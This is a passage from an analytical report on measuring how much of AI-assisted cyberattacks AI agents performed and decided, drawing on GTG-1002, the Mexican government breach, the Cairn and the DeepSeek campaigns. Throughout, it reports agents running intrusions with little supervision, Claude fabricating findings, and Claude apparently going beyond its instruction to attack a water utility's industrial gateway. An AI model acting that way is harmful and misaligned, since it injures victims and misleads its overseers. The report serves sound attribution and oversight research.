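Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thought critics were focusing on the wrong thing. He described the attacks themselves as trivial and told Live Science that he was worried by how far the AI had coordinated them. If he is right, a count of actions misses what was new about the case. A person could have run the same scanner with the same command, but here a model chose the command and used the result.

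In an interview with CyberScoop, Klein conceded that building the harness was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive", and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He responded to complaints that the report contained no technical indicators for defenders to search for by saying that Anthropic had shared them privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with the company. Private sharing helps those organisations protect themselves, but it doesn't let the public check the percentage.

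Klein also estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, so Claude's share can be roughly calculated from the time skilled humans would need. If one operator with Claude did the work of ten people, Claude and its tools replaced nine of them, or 90 percent of the labour. With two operators, the figure would be 80 percent. Klein did not give the number of operators or present his estimate as the source of Anthropic's range. Still, the 80 to 90 percent may be best read as a rough judgement of how much labour the group saved while the harness was running. On that reading the figure is believable, but it excludes the work of the people who built the harness.

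### The Mexican government breach

Investigators published much better counts for a breach of nine Mexican government organisations from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered records of the attack and released its full technical report on 10 April 2026, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for most of the hands-on intrusion, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from the victims' servers.

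Gambit found that Claude Code had generated and executed about 75 percent of the remote commands, which are commands run on victims' machines over a network connection. According to Gambit's totals, quoted in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions on the victims' systems. That is an average of 4.9 commands per prompt, 32 prompts per session and 156 commands per session.

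These averages show how much work each instruction led to, not the performed share. An operator who wrote no prompts after the first could still type most of the commands by hand. An average can also hide a wide spread, since some prompts may have led to a hundred commands and others to none.

If the 5,317 commands are the 75 percent that came from Claude Code, there were about 7,090 remote commands in all, and about 1,770 came from elsewhere. The attacker presumably typed some of these, because Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the campaign combined manual techniques with AI-assisted automation. Others may have come from the more than 400 custom scripts that Gambit recovered. If Claude wrote any of the scripts that issued these commands, those commands were also indirectly the agent's work.

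Claude's share also depends on whether prompts count as work. The 75 percent figure excludes the effort of writing 1,088 prompts. Adding each prompt to the total as one action by the operator would reduce Claude's share to about 65 percent (5,317 out of roughly 8,180).

Gambit's counts are more useful than Anthropic's range because they have a unit and come from a record that contains both the instructions and the actions. But they come from one company, and SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes Bloomberg's report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic's response is good evidence that someone used Claude in this way, but it does not confirm the 75 percent figure. Gambit's full report describes a single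 attacker, while VPN Central notes that Dark Reading had earlier reported a small group, probably of fewer than five people. The number of people would not affect a count of commands, but it would affect any estimate of the labour that Claude replaced.

### Why the two figures cannot be ranked

In July 2026 the security company Check Point published a report that covered both cases. The Straits Times' article on the report, *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, attributes about three-quarters of the commands in Mexico to Claude and 80 to 90 percent of the operation in the espionage case to AI. These figures don't show that the espionage campaign was more automated, because one is a share of commands and the other is a share of the operation.

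| | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach |
|---|---|---|
| Published share | 80 to 90 percent | About 75 percent |
| Unit | "Tactical work", undefined | Remote commands |
| AI work included | Claude's | Claude Code's, without GPT-4.1's analysis |
| Organisations | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Nine, all reported as breached |
| Evidence | Provider's logs, no counts published | Recovered records, some totals published |

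In the Mexican breach, the attacker's 17,550-line program sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 written reports. The reports aren't remote commands, so the 75 percent doesn't include them. Anthropic, by contrast, counted the analysis of stolen data as part of the work that Claude did for GTG-1002.

If a skilled human needed one minute for each remote command and one hour for each report, the two models would account for 99 percent of the work in the Mexican breach, measured in human time. At five minutes per report, they would account for 91 percent. These times are guesses, and a human attacker would probably not have written 2,597 reports. But changing the weights and scope is enough to move the Mexican figure from below Anthropic's range to above it.

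The count also depends on whether the investigator includes only an agent's work or all the work done by AI. Claude Code ran commands, read the results and continued. By VPN Central's description, GPT-4.1 received data from a program and returned text, so it was not an agent in the same sense. But The Straits Times reports that GPT-4.1 identified next targets and steps, and that the attacker passed this analysis back to Claude. An investigator could reasonably include or exclude GPT-4.1's analysis, as long as they state which they did when they publish the figure.

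Ranking the two campaigns would require applying the same weight to the same stages of both. Gambit's records might allow this for the Mexican breach. For GTG-1002, Anthropic would have to publish its counts of commands or tasks and an estimate of what the operators did outside Claude.

### Work before and after the intrusion

Both figures cover only part of the campaign, mainly the period while the agent was running, which is when its share of the work is likely to be highest. People do much of the remaining work beforehand, when they choose targets and set up servers, accounts and software, or afterwards, when they use or sell the data.

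The harness is probably the most important omission in the GTG-1002 case. Suppose the tactical work equalled 1,000 hours of skilled labour and Claude did 850 of them, or 85 percent. If people spent another 400 hours building the harness, Claude's share of the total would be 61 percent. Anthropic hasn't published the actual hours, so nobody outside the company can make this correction.

Reusing a harness complicates the calculation. If the group ran a second campaign of the same size with the same harness, the agent's share of that campaign would be 85 percent, because the group would not have to build the harness again. Its share of both campaigns together would be 71 percent. An investigator could assign all the building work to the first campaign or divide it among every campaign that used the harness. Without a consistent rule, an agent could appear to have taken over more of the work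 when its operators had only reused their software.

Choosing a target takes very little time. As one action among several thousand, it barely changes the performed share, no matter how much depends on it, so it belongs in the count of decisions.

Investigators often can't see the work done after an intrusion. In the Mexican case, according to Hackread, the attacker used access to the federal tax authority to build a service that created fake tax certificates. Someone had to design and run that service. A count of remote commands may include a few of the steps, but it would miss any work done on the attacker's own machine. Negotiating a sale could also take weeks without leaving any trace in the victim's or the provider's logs.

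These limits are reasonably clear from one published figure, "about 75 percent of remote command execution", but not from the other, "80 to 90 percent of the campaign".

### Failed, repeated and fabricated work

Agents fail often, and the share of the work they performed depends on whether the count includes failed intrusions. Suppose GTG-1002 succeeded against five of its 30 targets, with 500 actions by the agent and 150 by the operators for each, and failed against the other 25, with 100 actions by the agent and two by the operators for each. The agent's share would be 77 percent for the successful intrusions and 86 percent for all 30 targets. Including the failures raises the share because the agent did nearly all of the early searching, and the operators joined in only where it had found something.

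Failed actions should count in a measure of effort, because a person's failed attempts are also work. Many failures are useful too, since an attacker who finds that a password does not work can try elsewhere. But effort is a poor guide to how much the agent contributed to the result. If an agent made 900 attempts that achieved nothing and the operator then broke in with 100 commands, the agent's performed share would be 90 percent.

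Repetition is easier to deal with. If an agent sends the same command 50 times because it has lost track of what it has done, an investigator can count the series as one attempt. But commands that look alike may have different purposes, such as testing the same login on 50 different machines, so someone has to read the log rather than just remove duplicate lines.

Fabricated results are the hardest to handle. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result it claimed. A command that an agent ran but misreported still counts as effort, while one it only claimed to have run does not. In either case, the time people spent checking belongs in the denominator as human work, so an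 unreliable agent should have a lower share than a reliable one that ran the same commands.

An investigator can deal with most of this by publishing two figures, one for all attempts and one for actions that produced a real result. Suppose an agent took 900 actions, of which 300 failed, 100 were needless repeats and 50 produced made-up results. The operator took 100 actions, and ten failed. The agent performed 90 percent of all attempts (900 of 1,000) and 83 percent of those that produced a real result (450 of 540). The gap would be wider for a less reliable agent. Neither Anthropic's range nor Gambit's 75 percent comes with the second figure, but Anthropic's description of Claude's errors suggests that for GTG-1002 it would have been noticeably lower than the first.

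## Counting decisions and human checkpoints

An agent's decided share is the number of decisions it made, divided by the number that anyone made in the whole campaign. Some decisions matter more than others, so an investigator can also give each decision j a weight wⱼ:

decided share = (sum of wⱼ over the agent's decisions) ÷ (sum of wⱼ over all decisions)

The formula has the same form as the one for the performed share, but decisions are harder to count than actions. Each command leaves a line in a log, but an investigator has to infer a decision from what came before and after it. The ATT&CK catalogue doesn't help much, because it lists actions rather than decisions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) fitted 13,873 observations of malicious activity by Claude users into ATT&CK's categories and found no category for an agent's decision to change course during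 an attack.

### What counts as a decision point

A moment is a decision point if a real alternative existed and the choice changed what followed. An agent ordered to copy every file in a folder has no alternative while it copies them. An agent that has to test two passwords can start with either, but the order changes nothing if it will test both anyway. When an agent gives up on one server and turns to another, both conditions hold.

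Both conditions concern things that didn't happen, so a log contains only indirect evidence of them. The model's written reasoning may mention options it rejected, although this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect why the model acted. Comparing similar situations is more reliable. If an agent met the same obstacle at two victims and responded differently, it had at least two options. A provider could also rerun the model several times from the same point in the log to see whether its choice varies.

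Sometimes a rule in the harness, the software that runs the agent, determines the next step, so neither the agent nor a person chooses it at the time. According to Anthropic, the harness managed the transitions between phases in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A harness might, for example, have a rule that it always searches for weaknesses after mapping a network. Whoever wrote that rule made a decision, and it makes sense to count it once, however many times the software applies it.

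### How finely to divide decisions

An operator who approves a break-in makes one decision. The agent then chooses which weakness to use, what to do if the attempt fails and where to look once it is inside. It may make hundreds of such choices before the operator returns, so its share of the decisions depends heavily on how many of them the investigator counts. In this invented campaign, the operator makes five decisions.

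| What counts as a decision by the agent | Agent | Operator | Agent's decided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its overall plan for each stage | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Each change of target system or method | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Each choice of a command | 995 | 5 | 99.5% |

Counting decisions at the finest level gives a decided share almost the same as a performed share based on commands, so it adds little information, but counting them at the coarsest level leaves out most of what the agent chose.

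An investigator can decide how finely to count decisions by looking at their consequences. One workable rule is to count a choice only if another option would have changed which organisation the attackers targeted, which systems they reached, what they took or damaged, or whether they continued. This rule excludes a choice between two similar scanning tools but includes a move from one server to another. Two investigators could apply the rule to the same log and check how often they agree.

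### The operators' decisions in GTG-1002

Anthropic's web summary of the espionage campaign put human intervention at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report doesn't contain this count, but Anthropic does describe what the operators decided there:

- which target to attack
- whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in
- whether to use stolen logins to reach further systems
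- whether to enter particularly sensitive systems
- what data to take
- what data to keep

That makes six decisions, or five if choosing what to take and what to keep counts as one, or four if entering sensitive systems also counts as part of the decision about logins. The range may have come from this, though Anthropic has not explained it.

The word "campaign" is ambiguous, but the count of four to six decisions is probably per target. Anthropic's report describes operators starting "campaigns" by entering a target, and four to six decisions for the whole operation would not cover even the choice of roughly 30 targets. If the count is per target, 30 targets would involve at most 120 to 180 human decisions, and probably far fewer, because most targets never reached the later approvals.

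The operators made these decisions quickly, taking between 2 and 20 minutes for each review in Anthropic's two timed examples. If all four to six decisions took that long, the operators spent between eight minutes and two hours deciding per target. Even a short review can determine whether a break-in goes ahead, since an operator can call it off in a moment.

Anthropic counted only the human decisions, so it isn't possible to calculate the share that Claude made. Claude clearly made some too. Guru and colleagues report that it chose what to probe next without waiting for the operators and changed its approach when it met unexpected systems, but they did not count these choices. With five human decisions per target, Claude's share would be 80 percent if it made 20 decisions per target and 99 percent if it made 500.

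Guru and colleagues' June 2026 analysis also reported that a human directed the final download of data to the attackers' machine, which suggested to them that the operator had kept control of the consequential decisions. The November 2025 report had listed a download among Claude's steps, with the operators approving what to take. The two accounts are compatible if an operator ordered the download and Claude carried it out. In that case, the download counts toward the agent's share of the actions and the operators' share of the decisions.

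### Prompts and standing instructions

The attacker in the Mexican government breach wrote 1,088 prompts, or about 121 for each of the nine organisations. This doesn't necessarily show more human direction than four to six decisions per target, because a prompt isn't always a decision. A prompt may only say "Continue" or repeat an error message, and a single prompt can also contain several decisions, such as the choice of a victim, a method and the data to look for. Some prompts may also have contained another model's choices, because the attacker passed some of GPT-4.1's analysis on to Claude.

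Claude's share of the decisions depends heavily on how many prompts count as human decisions. If Claude made one real decision for every 20 of its 5,317 commands, it made 266. Its share would then be 20 percent if every prompt counted as a human decision, and 71 percent if only one in ten did. Someone would have to read the prompts to find out which is closer, and Gambit, the company that recovered them, has not published a breakdown of how many were decisions.

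Data on ordinary use suggests that many human messages do not change an agent's goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 times people interrupted Claude Code, its coding agent. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). In 17 percent of cases, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. They changed the requirements partway through in only 5 percent. Claude itself classified the reasons, and an attacker may write different messages from a programmer, so these percentages can't be applied directly to the Mexican prompts. They are still a good reason not to count each of the 1,088 prompts as a separate decision.

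Counting prompts can also understate how many decisions an operator made. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) describes an attacker who gave Claude Code a standing file of instructions that included methods and a framework for prioritising targets. Each time Claude ranked a target by that framework, it applied a decision the attacker had made in advance, which a count of the messages sent during the attacks would miss.

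The file left some decisions open. Claude analysed victims' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand from each. If the operator's only instruction in the file was to choose a suitable amount, the operator decided to demand a ransom and Claude decided its size. An investigator should therefore compare each choice with everything the operator wrote, including messages and files from before the attack began.

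### A worked example

In the invented log below, an agent makes six decisions and an operator makes four, two of which approve something the agent proposed. Each of the operator's decisions has a weight of three because more depends on it.

| | Decision | Who made it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which organisation to attack | Operator | 3 |
| 2 | Which of its systems to concentrate on | Agent | 1 |
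| 3 | Which weakness to use | Agent | 1 |
| 4 | Whether to break in | Operator, by approval | 3 |
| 5 | Where to turn after a failed attempt | Agent | 1 |
| 6 | Whether to use stolen logins | Operator, by approval | 3 |
| 7 | Which databases to search | Agent | 1 |
| 8 | Which files to copy | Agent | 1 |
| 9 | When to stop searching | Agent | 1 |
| 10 | Whether to sell the data or demand a ransom | Operator | 3 |

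Without weights, the agent's decided share is 6 ÷ 10, or 60 percent. With weights, the agent's decisions add up to 6 and the operator's to 12, so the agent's share is 6 ÷ 18, or 33 percent.

Suppose the operator had never refused either kind of request in earlier attacks. An investigator might conclude that the approvals were a formality and that the agent made decisions 4 and 6. The agent's unweighted share would then be 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent. Its weighted share would be 12 ÷ 18, or 67 percent, because the two decisions keep their weight of three. Lowering their weight to one would give 57 percent, but that would treat a break-in as less important merely because an agent chose it.

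| | All decisions weigh the same | Decisions 1, 4, 6 and 10 weigh three |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals count as the operator's | 60% | 33% |
| Approvals count as the agent's | 80% | 67% |

The same ten decisions can therefore support a claim that the agent made a third of them or four-fifths of them. The weight of three is also arbitrary. The other nine decisions all depend on the choice of victim, so an investigator could defend giving that choice a weight of ten. The list of decisions is more useful than any of the four percentages because readers can apply their own weights to it.

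### Testing whether a checkpoint is real

At a checkpoint, the agent waits for a human operator to approve, change or stop its next step. This counts as a human decision only if the operator could have chosen otherwise and sometimes would have. The most direct evidence is how often the operator refused. A few approvals prove little, because an operator who refuses half of all requests will still approve two in a row a quarter of the time. After 60 approvals without a refusal, an investigator can be 95 percent confident that the operator refuses fewer than 5 percent of such requests.

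But even a long run of approvals could mean that the agent only made good proposals, so it helps to look at what happened to the bad ones. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's results because some were false, which suggests the reviews were real, but Anthropic hasn't published how often the operators refused or changed a proposal.

The time an operator takes to approve a step is useful mainly for ruling out a real review. An operator who approves a step two seconds after receiving a ten-page report cannot have read it. At a typical reading speed of about 250 words a minute, GTG-1002's operators could have read 500 to 2,500 words in the 2 to 10 minutes before they approved a break-in. That is enough time to read a summary of the agent's findings, but not the full output of several hours' work.

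It also matters who prepared the information behind a decision. GTG-1002's operators reviewed findings and recommendations that Claude had written. If Claude left out an option, the operators might never have known about it, so Claude influenced even the decisions they made. An operator who opened the raw results had more control than one who saw only a recommendation.

Finally, the person needs the power to stop the agent, so the harness has to wait for an answer and a refusal has to prevent the action. If the agent continues after a minute without a reply, the operator has a chance to object, which is weaker than a checkpoint. The agent whose instructions Symantec captured was told to run its tools without asking permission, so its operators could have intervened only by interrupting it.

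Adding checkpoints can make each one less meaningful. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps suffer from "confirmation fatigue" and that such approvals won't produce safe behaviour. He was writing about ordinary users, but criminals presumably get the same fatigue, so five approvals per target may involve more human judgement than 500.

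### Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility

The worked example gave each approval entirely to either the operator or the agent. *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020), by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University, proposes a way to divide the credit when a person and a machine both contribute to an outcome, as with autonomous weapons. The person's share is the proportion of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known.

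The measure uses entropy, which is a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has possible results with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a checkpoint, let Z be the final outcome (attack or don't attack) and A the agent's recommendation. In this simple case, the human's responsibility is:

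responsibility = H(Z given A) ÷ H(Z)

If the agent's recommendation always determines the outcome, no uncertainty about the outcome remains once A is known, and the human's responsibility is 0. If the recommendation has no effect on the outcome, the human's responsibility is 1, or 100 percent.

For example, an agent might examine 100 systems and recommend attacking 50 of them. The operator reviews only those 50. If the operator refuses five, the attackers go after 45 of the 100 systems, so H(Z) is 0.99 bits. The operator refuses one in ten of the recommended systems, so the entropy for that group is 0.47 bits. The entropy for the other 50 is zero because none of them are attacked. The average across the two groups, H(Z given A), is 0.23 bits, and the operator's responsibility is 24 percent.

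| Operator's response to the 50 recommendations | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Approves all 50 | 0% |
| Refuses 5 | 24% |
| Refuses 25 | 62% |

Douer and Meyer concluded that a person's responsibility is often low even when their formal role is major. In the example, the operator refuses one recommendation in ten and approves every attack that takes place, but has only 24 percent of the responsibility. This is more reasonable than giving the operator full credit for all 50 decisions.

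The measure can give odd results at checkpoints. If the investigator leaves out the 50 systems that the agent rejected, the agent recommends an attack in every remaining case. Its recommendation then carries no information, and the operator's measured responsibility rises from 24 to 100 percent. The investigator therefore needs a record of what the agent dropped without asking. The measure also can't distinguish careful refusals from random ones, so it would assign 100 percent of the responsibility to an operator who ignored the agent and tossed a coin.

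This measure also needs many similar decisions, since probabilities can't be estimated from one choice. It therefore suits repeated approvals but not a single decision such as the one to spy on a particular government. No published account of GTG-1002 or the Mexican breach includes the refusals needed to calculate it.

### How people supervise agents in ordinary use

Comparing an attacker's supervision with normal use makes it easier to judge how unusual that supervision is. Claude Code is a relevant tool for this comparison because GTG-1002 used it, and Guru and colleagues found that 80 percent of the 832 banned accounts they studied had misused it.

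In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked on each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. These longest turns then became somewhat shorter.

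By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from checking each step in advance to watching for problems.

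A log with no approvals can make a supervised agent look unsupervised, which matters when counting decisions. An operator who watches an agent for three hours and has no reason to interrupt it leaves the same record as one who is asleep. Interruptions are therefore useful evidence that someone was watching, but their absence is weak evidence that nobody was.

Agents also create checkpoints themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of the cases where it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Stops that offer a choice help an investigator because the agent has identified the decision point and written down the alternatives.

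Anthropic warns that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, partly because a better model may finish the same task sooner. The company also has a limited view of products that other firms build on its models, where a person may review the agent's work later without leaving a trace in Anthropic's records. Human review in a criminal's harness could also go unrecorded.

### The campaign NorForge observed

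*Inside Cairn* (2026), a report by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, describes a hacker who left AI agents unattended for much longer. The agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in September and October 2026. The hacker ran them with Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates several AI agents working on one problem. Some attackers had left their Cairn control panels open to anyone on the internet, and Fagerland found more than 20 that were probably malicious. He attributes 14 of them to one group or person who wrote in Chinese.

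Cairn's records are unusually well suited to counting decisions. The operator gives each project a starting point and a goal. The agents then post "facts" they have discovered and "intents", which describe what they have decided to do next. The operator can add "hints" during the work. An investigator could remove any intents that changed nothing, then compare the number left with the number of hints and initial instructions. Fagerland describes how these records work, but no published account of the campaign gives the totals.

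Reuters independently reviewed the Chinese-speaking hacker's activity, and The Business Times carried its article as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. The campaign began on 25 September and targeted online shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had breached the sites of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were in Chinese, so the 100-character limit on them allowed more content than it would in English. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* equates their length with under 100 English words.

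Some of the agents' decisions were substantial. In one case Reuters describes, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had broken in through it. Abandoning the application and choosing the control panel would both count as decision points under a rule based on consequences.

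The number of breaches is based mainly on the panels' records. The home appliance maker SharkNinja and two smaller businesses confirmed they were affected, and the farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had taken "necessary remediation actions". iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that the news site The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions. Agents sometimes falsely report success, so the true number could be lower.

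Fagerland told Reuters that the case showed agents completing complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. That claim covers only the intrusions, and the campaign began before them and continued after them. *Inside Cairn* concludes that the group wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from them later, so someone still had to decide how to use the access.

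Accounts also differ on who chose the victims. iXBT writes that the agents selected the shops. But a typical task that Fagerland translated already described the sites as confirmed shops with traffic in a certain range, where a test had shown that customers could place orders. This suggests that the shops were selected before the Cairn agents started work, probably by software applying the operator's criteria.

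### Unattended time per instruction

The NorForge case suggests a measure that needs neither a list of decisions nor any weights:

unattended time per instruction = total time the agents worked without new human input ÷ number of human instructions

If the hacker wrote one instruction for each site and then left the agents alone, a successful breach involved about 23 hours of unattended work. This is far longer than the stretches of work in ordinary use or in Anthropic's examples from GTG-1002.

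| Setting | Work between human inputs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in ordinary use, median turn | About 45 seconds |
| Claude Code in ordinary use, longest one in a thousand turns | More than 45 minutes |
| GTG-1002, two timed examples | 1 to 6 hours |
| NorForge's Chinese-speaking hacker, successful breaches | About 23 hours |

The measure is simple to calculate if the log is complete, and an agent can't easily inflate it by splitting its work into small commands. It is good evidence of how rarely the operator intervened. But an agent, like a script, can run for a long time without deciding much, so the measure should supplement a count of decisions.

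The 23-hour figure also covers only successful attempts. iXBT reports an average success rate of about 10 percent across the groups Fagerland examined, but cautions that their tasks differed. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three attackers, whose aims included lasting access and financial theft. Nobody has published how long the failed attempts lasted. If they averaged five hours and made up 90 percent of attempts, the figure for all attempts would be about seven hours.

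The published cost differs about tenfold depending on whether it is calculated per successful hack or per project. Reuters gives about $50 per successful hack, which is the estimated total of $5,000 divided by about 100 breaches. iXBT gives an average of about $5 per project, including failures.

The number of instructions is uncertain too. Fagerland found signs of extensive automation in how the group supplied tasks to Cairn, so a person may have written one template that software copied for each group of sites. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* attributes 1,139 projects to this hacker. If those projects averaged seven hours and all came from one template, the agents worked for about 8,000 hours on a single human instruction. The amount of work per human input could also be much lower than 23 hours. If the operator had added four hints during a 23-hour project,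 the agents would have averaged 4.6 hours of work for each of the five human inputs.

Elapsed time has the same drawback here as in a performed share. Fagerland believes the hacker combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model. A faster or more capable model might have broken into the same sites in six hours with no more supervision. Several agents may also have worked on a project at once, or a project may have spent part of its 23 hours waiting for an agent to become free.

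Missing records can inflate the measure further. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed an agent's session from 7 May 2026 but recovered no operator input after the initial task. The operator may have sent nothing more, or the later messages may not have survived. An investigator who assumed the operator sent nothing more would count the whole session as unattended.

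## Telling what the operator wanted from what the agent chose

An agent that works for a day without new input is still working from an instruction. The operator ordered some of its actions, and others follow from those orders. The rest are the agent's initiative, where it chose a goal, target or means that no instruction specified. The share of the campaign that the agent decided doesn't show whether its choices served the operator's wishes or went against them, so an investigator also has to sort the consequential actions by how they relate to the instructions.

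### Four kinds of action

Suppose an operator tells an agent to break into a company and copy its customer database, and the agent also has a file of standing instructions that includes leaving the backups alone. The agent's actions then fall into four categories.

| Category | Test | Example | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | An instruction specifies the action | Copying the customer database | One instruction that matches the action |
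| Implied | Almost any way of carrying out the instruction would include it | Logging in to the database server | The instruction, and knowledge of what the task requires |
| Chosen within the goal | The instruction left real alternatives, and the agent picked one that serves the goal | Getting in through a supplier's account | Every instruction in force at the time |
| Outside or against the instruction | The action doesn't serve the stated goal, or it breaks a limit | Copying the payroll too, or deleting the backups | Every instruction in force, and preferably the operator's reaction |

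A single message can prove that the operator named an action, but it is much harder to prove that the agent chose it, because the order could be in any message the investigator hasn't recovered. When records are incomplete, the investigator therefore needs another verdict, "undetermined". Suppose an investigator sorts 40 consequential actions and finds that the operator named or implied 22, the agent took 8 on its own initiative, and 10 can't be determined. The agent's initiative then accounts for between 20 percent (8 of 40) and 45 percent (18 of 40) of the actions. Publishing that range is better than leaving out the undetermined actions, which would give a misleadingly exact 27 percent (8 of 30).

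Whether an instruction implied an action or the agent chose it is partly a matter of judgement. An investigator could ask several penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, how they would have carried out the same instruction. If nearly all would have taken the action, the instruction implied it.

An agent may have written a standing file itself, since some harnesses let agents save notes or procedures for later sessions. A line that looks like an operator's order may therefore record the agent's own earlier choice. The file's edit history, or the log of the session that created it, can show who wrote it.

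The operator's reaction is also evidence of what they wanted, but it can't turn the agent's earlier choice into an order. If the operator sees the stolen payroll and asks for more files like it, the first theft was still the agent's initiative, while the operator named the later ones. Selling the payroll without comment shows that the operator welcomed the theft, which matters for blame, but not that they wanted it beforehand. A rebuke or a new prohibition is good evidence that the action was unwanted. Silence is weak evidence unless the records show that the operator saw the result.

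### The water utility in Monterrey

The Mexican government breach also reached the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Gambit, which had recovered the attacker's records, asked the industrial security company Dragos to analyse that part. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and then told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude found a server that connects the office network to industrial systems and judged it strategically significant. It researched the product and ran a large automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

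Dragos says that Claude "independently" identified the importance of these systems and that the attacker had no earlier aim of targeting them. Different parts of the episode fall into different categories among the four.

The instruction implied finding the server, since searching a network turns up the servers on it. Deciding that the server was important was probably Claude's choice within the goal. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, so they are unlikely to have told Claude what to look for. If the attacker made a general request to pick out the most valuable systems, they ordered Claude to rank them, but Claude still decided which came first.

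The password attempt is harder to classify. Gathering intelligence doesn't normally require breaking into another system, so on a narrow reading the attempt went beyond the instruction. But the attacker had been using Claude to break into government systems for weeks, and earlier messages may have told it to attack any promising target. The attacker could also have read Claude's finding and explicitly told it to make the attempt. The campaign included more than 1,000 prompts, so there were many chances to send such a message.

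Dragos doesn't quote any of the prompts in its summary, so an outsider can't tell whether the operator asked for the password attempt or Claude chose it. Its analysts examined more than 350 artifacts, but most were AI-written scripts, which show what Claude built but give little evidence of who asked for it. Someone who knows nothing about industrial control can still want to get into a water company's pumps, so the attacker's lack of expertise is also weak evidence that they had no such aim beforehand.

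A short account can easily omit this uncertainty. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes hackers using commercial AI tools "to plan and execute" the attack. That wording presents the whole episode as the operator's plan, while Dragos's word "independently" could lead a reader to credit Claude with all of it.

### The DeepSeek and Hermes Agent campaign

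Unit 42's session from 7 May 2026 comes from a campaign that OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) listed at the end of July. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, ran a DeepSeek model in the open-source harness Hermes Agent and sent it commands through Telegram.

The agent first targeted Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but its attempts failed because of how the one vulnerable target was set up. It then surveyed ten families of products and chose n8n, which automates office workflows and had 25,209 installations visible in China. According to Unit 42, the agent sampled about 100 of these and probed roughly 40. Three were running vulnerable versions, but it couldn't break into them. It scanned more than 50 others without success, which is where the recovered data ends.

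Unit 42 doesn't quote the attacker's initial task, so we can't tell from its text whether the agent stayed within the goal when it switched from Langflow to n8n. The switch was within the goal if the attacker asked for break-ins at any vulnerable Chinese organisation, but outside it if the task was to attack Langflow. The focus on China could equally have come from the attacker or the agent. But the agent was following an instruction when it used the attacker's own search script to look for systems, because he had written a standing procedure that told it to.

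UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the attack as launched "after a single human prompt" because no input was recovered after the initial task. That may be right, but the attacker could message the agent at any time, and the records show at least one other command, to start a file server. The agent ran the server from the attacker's home directory, which exposed his tools, target lists and session logs to the internet. This mistake allowed Unit 42 to study the campaign.

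The file server also shows why an investigator should classify the details of an action separately from the action itself. The operator had asked for the server, but unless he also specified the folder, the agent chose it, and he would surely have rejected the choice. Unit 42 judged the exposure to be unintentional because he had been careful elsewhere, emptying directories after use and turning off another AI tool's conversation logs. Such habits are evidence of what an operator wanted that doesn't depend on his instructions.

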